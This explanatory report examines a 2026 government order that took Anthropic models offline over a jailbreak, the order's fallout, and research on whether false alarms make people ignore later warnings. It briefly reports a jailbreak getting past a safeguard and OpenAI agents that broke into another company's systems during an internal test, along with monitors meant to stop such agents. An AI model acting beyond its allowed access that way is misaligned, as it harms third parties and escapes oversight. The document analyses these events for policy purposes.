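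The biology update shows that Anthropic can measure overblocking and reduce it within weeks, although the update was unrelated to Amazon's technique. As of December, Anthropic does not appear to have announced a comparable improvement to the classifier it added after the June order. It could settle how much that classifier interferes with defensive work by publishing the share of coding sessions that Fable 5 handed to another model before June 12 and after July 1.

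### Trust between Anthropic and officials

In mid-June a senior official told Fox Business that the episode had damaged Anthropic's relationship with the government. The network reported that officials in the White House and at the Commerce and Treasury departments felt the company could have avoided export controls by engaging more deeply with their concerns. Anthropic's side disputed this.

Relations between Anthropic and the government improved once the models returned, at least in public. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) described an "uneasy truce" and noted that Anthropic had strong reasons to keep it, since open hostility could have endangered its share sale. Lutnick said in September that he trusted the company, and Amodei had dinner with Trump later that month.

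Federal contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to a company filing reported by Mint, although Bove had earlier written that Anthropic relied heavily on them. The government has much more influence through its power to take a product away from every customer than through these contracts. Anthropic had also been in conflict with the Pentagon since February, so it is hard to say how much of the remaining distrust comes from the June order.

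### Customers and allied governments

The order showed businesses that a government could remove an AI model without notice and for an unknown length of time. The law firm Steptoe advised firms not to let anything critical depend on a single model. It also pointed out that export controls in particular might require an international firm to decide which employees can use a tool based on their citizenship, so two lawyers on the same case could need different software.

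A business can protect itself by keeping a second supplier ready, but it then has to test its work on both models and pay to maintain both connections, even if it never uses the backup. No published survey shows how many customers took this precaution after June, or how many had already done so.

Foreign customers have an additional reason to worry, because the order was aimed at them. Fortune (2026) suggested on June 16 that they might move towards suppliers in their own countries, though it noted that Europe had no real alternative. *Fable's Return and Fallout* argued that countries that see Washington limit access to leading models have a strong incentive to build their own or find less restrictive partners. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, DeepLearning.AI's founder, sits on Amazon's board.

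These are arguments about what governments might do, and the little evidence from June points the other way. While both models were offline, Anthropic opened an office in Seoul and signed an agreement with South Korea's science ministry on AI safety and cybersecurity, according to Pokee AI's *America's First AI Software Export Ban Leaves Anthropic's Flagship Models Dark*. It also announced deals with several large Korean companies, including Samsung SDS and NAVER. The parties had probably negotiated these agreements before the order, so the signings show that South Korea did not withdraw, but it may still have been worried. A government that decided in June to build its own model would also need much longer than six months to do so.

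### Did developers strip out defensive abilities?

The open letter against the order eventually attracted nearly 150 signatories, Axios reported. Many security experts feared that developers would remove their models' ability to find software flaws to avoid a similar punishment. Moussouris wrote on X that no new leading model could come out if officials kept to their position. The administration was also calling the outside expert who had assessed Amazon's report for Anthropic a "radical Democrat", which could discourage other researchers from offering unwelcome technical opinions.

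New models kept coming after the shutdown, and they kept getting better at finding flaws. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, had told Fortune that this kind of regulation had a "chilling effect" on research, and the article suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. OpenAI released a limited preview of GPT-5.6 ten days after the article, followed in September by GPT-6 Astra, which was much better at hacking.

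Developers have instead restricted who can use those abilities. OpenAI did this with Astra and attributed the restrictions to the model's Critical rating. Anthropic had planned a similar split between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before the order. The experts' fear may still be partly justified, because security workers outside the approved groups get a less helpful model. Moussouris argues that every American developer is now under pressure to block too much. This is plausible, but no developer is known to have said that it tightened its safeguards because of what happened to Anthropic.

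### Which later decisions came from the June order?

Many important decisions about AI followed within four months of the shutdown. The table separates those that a source connects to it from those that merely came later.

| Later decision | Connection to the June order |
|---|---|
| **Anthropic promises government testers earlier access to models** (June 30) | **Direct.** The company announced it with Fable 5's return, though some of the work was already under way |
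| **Anthropic drafts a common scale for jailbreaks** (July) | **Direct.** The company said the events had made the need clear |
| **OpenAI limits the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request** (June 26) | **Similar concern.** The request reportedly came from the same kind of worry about hacking |
| **OpenAI pauses some training and internal use of models** (from July) | **Later only.** OpenAI cited the behaviour of its own models |
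| **Amodei calls on the industry to slow down** (September) | **Later only.** Reuters connected the call to hacking by AI agents |
| **Trump largely rejects calls for more regulation** (September) | **Later only.** He was responding to a wider debate about AI safety |

The shutdown may have indirectly influenced some later decisions, since a company that has watched a competitor lose its main product may be quicker to pause a worrying model before officials intervene. But OpenAI had a more immediate reason, because its own agents had broken into another company's systems. It would probably have paused the work even if Fable 5 had stayed online.

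Anthropic also treats the two subjects separately in its filing. It lists the June controls as a risk to its business. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, it cites the recent hacking incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI systems act with too much freedom. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will host embedded evaluators regardless of what other companies do, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does.

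Trump's opposition in September to new rules was compatible with the order that took two models offline, because the administration objected to general regulation while keeping the power to act against a particular company. Developers therefore face few fixed requirements but can't tell which finding will lead to the next order. Linthicum predicted in June that the government and Anthropic would make peace within 48 hours and clash again six weeks later. The settlement took two weeks, and the October filing mentioned no second order.

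### Benefits claimed for the shutdown

Steptoe reports that Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said he agreed with the order and called the models' reach into federal and financial systems "very concerning". According to Bove, Lutnick wrote that two weeks of work with Anthropic had ensured Fable 5's "alignment" with American interests. In these statements, neither man identified an attack that the order prevented.

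The repair is the most concrete result of the shutdown. Government pressure probably made Anthropic fix the flaw sooner, since the company could not sell its best model until officials were satisfied. But Anthropic could have trained the same classifier while Fable 5 stayed online, perhaps with a cruder temporary block on the jailbreak technique. Taking the model offline therefore only prevented the harm that attackers would have done with the jailbreak during those two weeks, which, on the public evidence, would have been small.

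Earlier access for government testers could be more valuable in the long run. The June order expanded an existing arrangement. Government testers had examined Fable 5 before its release, and Anthropic says it has worked with federal testers for nearly two years. The value of earlier access will depend mainly on whether officials who find a problem can settle it with the developer before customers rely on the model.

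The work on a common scale for rating jailbreaks is the most likely lasting benefit of the dispute. By November the industry had a public framework. The dispute gave its developers a reason to hurry, though they could have written it without an 18-day recall.

### What the July incidents say about late alarms

In June the government acted on a jailbreak that had caused no known harm. Supporters of such early action can fairly cite the break-in at Hugging Face a month later, where proof of the danger came only after someone had been hurt.

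However, the break-in does not show that the June order was right. Amazon had found a way for a customer to get help from a public model, whereas OpenAI's models acted on their own in an internal test. Recalling every public model with a narrow jailbreak would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

The incident is a much better argument for monitoring models during training and testing, with alarms that can stop an agent quickly, as OpenAI's monitors are now meant to do.

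## Do false alarms make people ignore later warnings?

A false alarm may do harm long after a restriction ends if it makes people less willing to act on the next warning. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, after Aesop's fable of the boy who cried wolf. Most of the research on it concerns tornado warnings and laboratory tasks, and the results conflict.

### How the effect would work

The usual explanation is that each false alarm makes people think the next warning is less likely to be true. Suppose people judge a source by the share of its warnings that came true. Someone who remembers four warnings, two of them true, will give the next one a 50% chance. After three false alarms in a row, that falls to two out of seven, or 29%. Someone who remembers 40 warnings, 20 of them true, will drop only to 47% after the same three false alarms. The effect should therefore be strongest when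 people have little experience of the source.

A lower estimate of the danger doesn't always change what people should do. Under the decision rule for restricting a model, a minor precaution against a large loss is worthwhile even when the danger is unlikely. Half an hour in a basement is a small inconvenience compared with death, so sheltering from a tornado makes sense at a probability of 29% as well as 50%. False alarms should matter more for disruptive precautions, such as evacuating a city or taking an AI model offline.

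People also have to notice that an alarm was false, and they may not. The US National Weather Service counts a tornado warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. It doesn't tell the public afterwards, so people judge from what they see and hear.

### Deaths and injuries from tornadoes

Roughly three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. This share is called the false-alarm ratio, and it was 68% in the earlier example of 1,000 AI models.

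The strongest evidence for a cry-wolf effect comes from casualty records. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios. It estimated that an increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a typical difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and injuries by 14% to 32%, depending on how the ratio was measured. The estimates account for other influences, including the tornado's strength and how much advance warning people had.

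They also found that false alarms and advance warning time had about equal effects on casualties. They concluded that forecasters could not save lives just by issuing warnings more readily, because the extra false alarms would cancel the benefit of catching more tornadoes.

Deaths matter most, but casualty records don't show what people did when they heard a warning. Places with many false alarms may differ in other ways that make their tornadoes deadlier. To find out whether people stop responding, researchers have to ask them.

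### What people did when warned

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 people within about a month of one of 17 tornadoes or tornado warnings between 2008 and 2010, and asked what each person had done. They compared the answers with the local false-alarm ratio over about three years.

People in places with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to protect themselves. The researchers estimated that when the ratio was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of taking some protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing were about 39% lower.

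The same survey makes it harder to believe the usual explanation, that false alarms lower people's trust in the next warning. About 65% of respondents rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("all the time"), although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. Their ratings did not predict whether they took action. If people didn't think false alarms were common, it is unclear how the alarms could have lowered their trust. They may have formed a habit of ignoring warnings without keeping count of the false ones. Alternatively, something else about the places with high false alarm ratios may explain the result. The survey covered only 17 places, so a few unusual ones could have strongly influenced the result, and the researchers urged considerable caution.

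A larger study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no such pattern in four online surveys of more than 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states. On average, participants guessed that 39% of local tornado warnings were false, while the true ratio in their counties averaged nearly 90%. Their guesses were unrelated to the true ratios, and the true ratios did not predict who had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted.

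Small sample size is unlikely to explain why Lim and colleagues found no effect. Their published figures imply that a false alarm ratio 10 percentage points higher lowered the odds of acting by at most about 3% in one pair of surveys and 6% in the other, well short of the 18% that Trainor and colleagues estimated. The comparison is rough, because Lim and colleagues asked about past tornadoes that participants might have remembered badly. The counties they studied also had such high ratios that few people lived anywhere with mostly accurate warnings, and a cry-wolf effect could have reached its full strength at ratios well below 90%.

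Participants also predicted how they would react to a false alarm. About 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, but 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings. Relief and gratitude, but not anger, rose sharply after false alarms. People's predictions of their own behaviour are weaker evidence than their actual behaviour, but these answers suggest that many people don't resent false alarms.

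The casualty records are a good reason to take the cry-wolf effect seriously, but the surveys don't establish how it works or whether it is widespread. Victoria University of Wellington's summary of the wider research, *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026), concludes that false alarms generally don't make people less willing to respond if they understand the basis for the warning.

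According to Lim and colleagues, *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found that missed tornadoes, as well as false alarms, lowered trust in the National Weather Service and made people less inclined to respond in future. Forecasters who warn less often to protect public trust may therefore still lose it if they miss more tornadoes.

### An experiment with icy roads

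In a laboratory, researchers can vary the number of false alarms and keep everything else the same. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide, night after night, whether to salt a town's roads. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) describes the payoffs. Salting cost $1,000 in play money, and not salting cost $5,000 if it froze, so salting was worthwhile when the chance of freezing was at least 20%. Students could win a little real money by deciding well.

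Most participants got advice from a computer aid, which recommended salt once the chance of freezing reached 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. The table shows the results for the 354 students in the analysis, apart from a comparison group that got no advice. The number of missed freezes is calculated from LeClerc's other figures. A compliance score of 1 means the advice had no influence on people's choices, and a higher score means they followed it more.

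| Chance of freezing that triggered advice to salt | Times the aid advised salting | False alarms | Freezing nights missed, out of 18 | Trust, from 1 to 6 | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| **20%** | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| **30%** | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| **40%** | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | 2.76 | 1.00 |

People trusted the most alarm-prone aid least, as the cry-wolf effect predicts. But they trusted the 40% aid as much as any other, even though it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights, and they followed its advice least. An organisation that judged its warnings only by reported trust could end up choosing a system that misses most real dangers.

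Half of the participants who got advice also saw the probability of freezing. Seeing it helped more than a small cut in false alarms did. Among people using the 20% aid, those who saw the probability had a compliance score of 1.20, compared with 1.11 for those who did not. Their decisions had an average expected cost of $991 a night, compared with about $1,050 for the others. Perfect use of the advice would have brought the cost down to $920. For people who saw only the advice, moving from the 20% aid to the 30% aid made no significant difference, but this reduced the false-alarm ratio by only four percentage points, and a much larger cut might have had more effect.

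The experiment is better evidence about how people use odds than about how long they remember a false alarm. The participants were students who could lose at most a small prize, whereas a mayor who closes the schools on a bad forecast has to face angry parents. The students also found out every time whether the roads had frozen.

### False alarms and misses from a machine

Many alarms go to operators who watch a machine while doing something else. Researchers distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (trusting that all is well when it is silent). In theory, false alarms reduce only compliance, and missed dangers reduce only reliance.

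Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that failed 40 times in 80 rounds. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded 32 times when nothing was wrong. A fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 failures. Both faulty alarms were therefore right in 60% of rounds.

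The students with the false alarms were the worst at telling real failures from harmless readings, and were significantly worse than students with no alarm. They also tracked the target less accurately than the group with the perfect alarm, even while their alarm was silent. They seem to have kept checking the gauge because they no longer trusted the alarm, whether it sounded or stayed silent. False alarms therefore damaged both compliance and reliance, while misses appeared to damage only reliance.

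Yet the students with frequent false alarms still responded to 93% of the real alarms, compared with 96% in the group with a perfect alarm. They could check an alarm by looking at the gauge. Their main problem was accepting 35% of the false alarms. With only about eight students in each group, the exact figures are uncertain, but the experiment shows that false alarms can harm people's work without making them ignore real danger.

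### When regulators paused a vaccine

A product recall is more like a pause in the use of a medicine than like a tornado warning. In April 2021, US health agencies recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six of nearly seven million recipients developed a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot. They lifted the pause after ten days and added a warning. The danger from clots was real but very rare, so the alarm was not false, although people could still disagree about whether a nationwide pause was proportionate.

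KFF, a health research organisation, surveyed American adults during the pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccinations and in the days after it ended. Fewer than half were confident that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine was safe, compared with about two-thirds for each of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines. Most people evidently did not consider all Covid-19 vaccines equally unsafe. But a single survey can't show how much of the gap the pause caused. It also measured confidence in the vaccines rather than in the regulators, and someone could lose confidence in a vaccine because they trusted the regulators' warning.

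A survey after an AI recall would have the same ambiguity. Customers who avoided a model that had just returned might still believe the original alarm, or might only fear another shutdown. Researchers would need to ask separately about the model, its developer and the government, preferably before and after the alarm.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2

People who think AI companies exaggerate dangers often cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam. It published a version less than a tenth the size, then released larger ones in May and August. Two researchers from Brown University published their own full-size version in August, which weakened the case for holding back the original. In November, OpenAI released the full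 model and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

From the start, critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity, and "too dangerous to release" became a running joke among AI researchers. Later evidence has mostly supported the critics' view that GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous. OpenAI published GPT-2 in full, without a repair like Fable 5's, so the model's later record is a much fairer test of the original alarm. Still, people can rarely tell which model wrote a piece of spam, so OpenAI could have missed some misuse.

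OpenAI had also described the staged release as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right, but many people remembered a confident prediction of danger. A developer that restricts a model as a precaution may therefore be blamed for a false alarm even if it never claimed to have shown that the model was dangerous.

It is much harder to show that the warning about GPT-2 made people ignore later ones. Seven years later, some critics called the threat from Claude Mythos Preview overblown, but US officials took it seriously. The critics might have doubted Anthropic anyway, since it had a commercial interest in making its model seem powerful.

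### Where the findings fit AI, and where they don't

The research applies best to the automated monitors inside AI companies. OpenAI's staff, for example, can check an alert against the logs, much as the students could check the gauge, and can often quickly learn whether it was right. If most alerts are false, staff may still respond to the real ones but have less attention for their other work. A company could test this by adding simulated breaches and measuring how many its staff catch.

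Public alarms about whole models are much rarer than tornado warnings. The people Lim and colleagues surveyed lived in counties that had averaged about 13 tornado warnings in five years. Between May 2025 and September 2026, developers raised six alarms about their own models, all from two companies and covering several kinds of danger. With so few alarms, one conspicuous mistake could greatly change people's opinion of a source. There are also too few to measure a false-alarm ratio, let alone compare places or periods with different ratios.

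It is also often unclear which AI alarms were false. Four of the six developer alarms are still unresolved, whereas a tornado warning can be checked against whether a tornado touched down, though people may not hear the result. People may judge unresolved alarms by what they already think of the source. In the survey by Trainor and colleagues, people who trusted their local forecasters thought false alarms were rarer, regardless of the actual local false alarm ratio. Someone who distrusts Anthropic or the government could likewise count an unresolved alarm as false.

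Fixing the problem behind a true AI alarm can also make the alarm look false, whereas sheltering from a tornado doesn't affect the tornado. Customers might then trust the next warning less because the fix worked.

Developers and officials also have conflicts of interest that weather forecasters mostly lack. People may discount warnings from developers and officials for that reason, even if there has never been a false alarm, so reducing false alarms would not remove all the distrust.

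Finally, Anthropic was legally required to obey the June order, whereas households can ignore a tornado warning, so Anthropic's compliance is not evidence that it believed the government. If false alarms made developers trust a government less, the effects would more likely appear in voluntary decisions, such as how early to report a problem or whether to agree to a review. Anthropic and officials were friendlier in public after June, but both had other reasons to get along, so this doesn't settle whether the order damaged trust.

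### Giving the odds and explaining mistakes

The road-salting experiment suggests that a warning should include both the probability of the danger and advice on what to do. For an AI model, the probability would need to refer to a specific claim. A hypothetical notice about Fable 5 could have said that the technique certainly got past a safeguard, that officials saw a 20% chance that it unlocked the full hacking ability of Mythos 5, and that they expected test results within a week. Readers could then have disputed the 20% while accepting that the technique got past the safeguard.

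A probability also makes it easier to judge the source fairly. If officials give a 20% chance of danger and there turns out to be none, that one result doesn't show they were wrong. Over many such warnings, about one in five should turn out to be real. The forecasts in LeClerc's experiment came from a field with a long record of predictions and outcomes, but AI evaluators don't yet have one for catastrophic dangers. They could start by giving odds on smaller questions they can settle quickly, such as whether a jailbreak will work on a second model, and publishing how often they were right.

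Explaining a mistake may help too. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to describe a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then failed to happen, and 35% described a warning without good cause, with a few of them mentioning lies. A source that explains what it knew at the time, as METR did when it corrected its time horizons, gives people a reason to see its mistake as the first kind. The survey did not test whether such explanations change how people respond to the next warning, so their benefit is a reasonable inference, not a finding.

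Fear of crying wolf can also discourage people from giving warnings they should give. *Crying wolf* (Caviola, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) reports ten studies with 5,342 participants, including AI researchers and local policymakers. Participants were reluctant to warn about unlikely but large-scale risks because they expected to be blamed for being alarmist and wasting resources if nothing happened. They were more reluctant when they would be the only one giving the warning or when the risk was speculative. Both conditions apply to an evaluator with an unconfirmed result that no colleague has reproduced.

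Caviola and colleagues suggest letting experts warn anonymously. Stating the odds could also reduce the fear of blame, since a tester who reports a 10% chance of serious danger has already said it is unlikely. This protects testers only if officials and journalists repeat the 10% when they pass the warning on.
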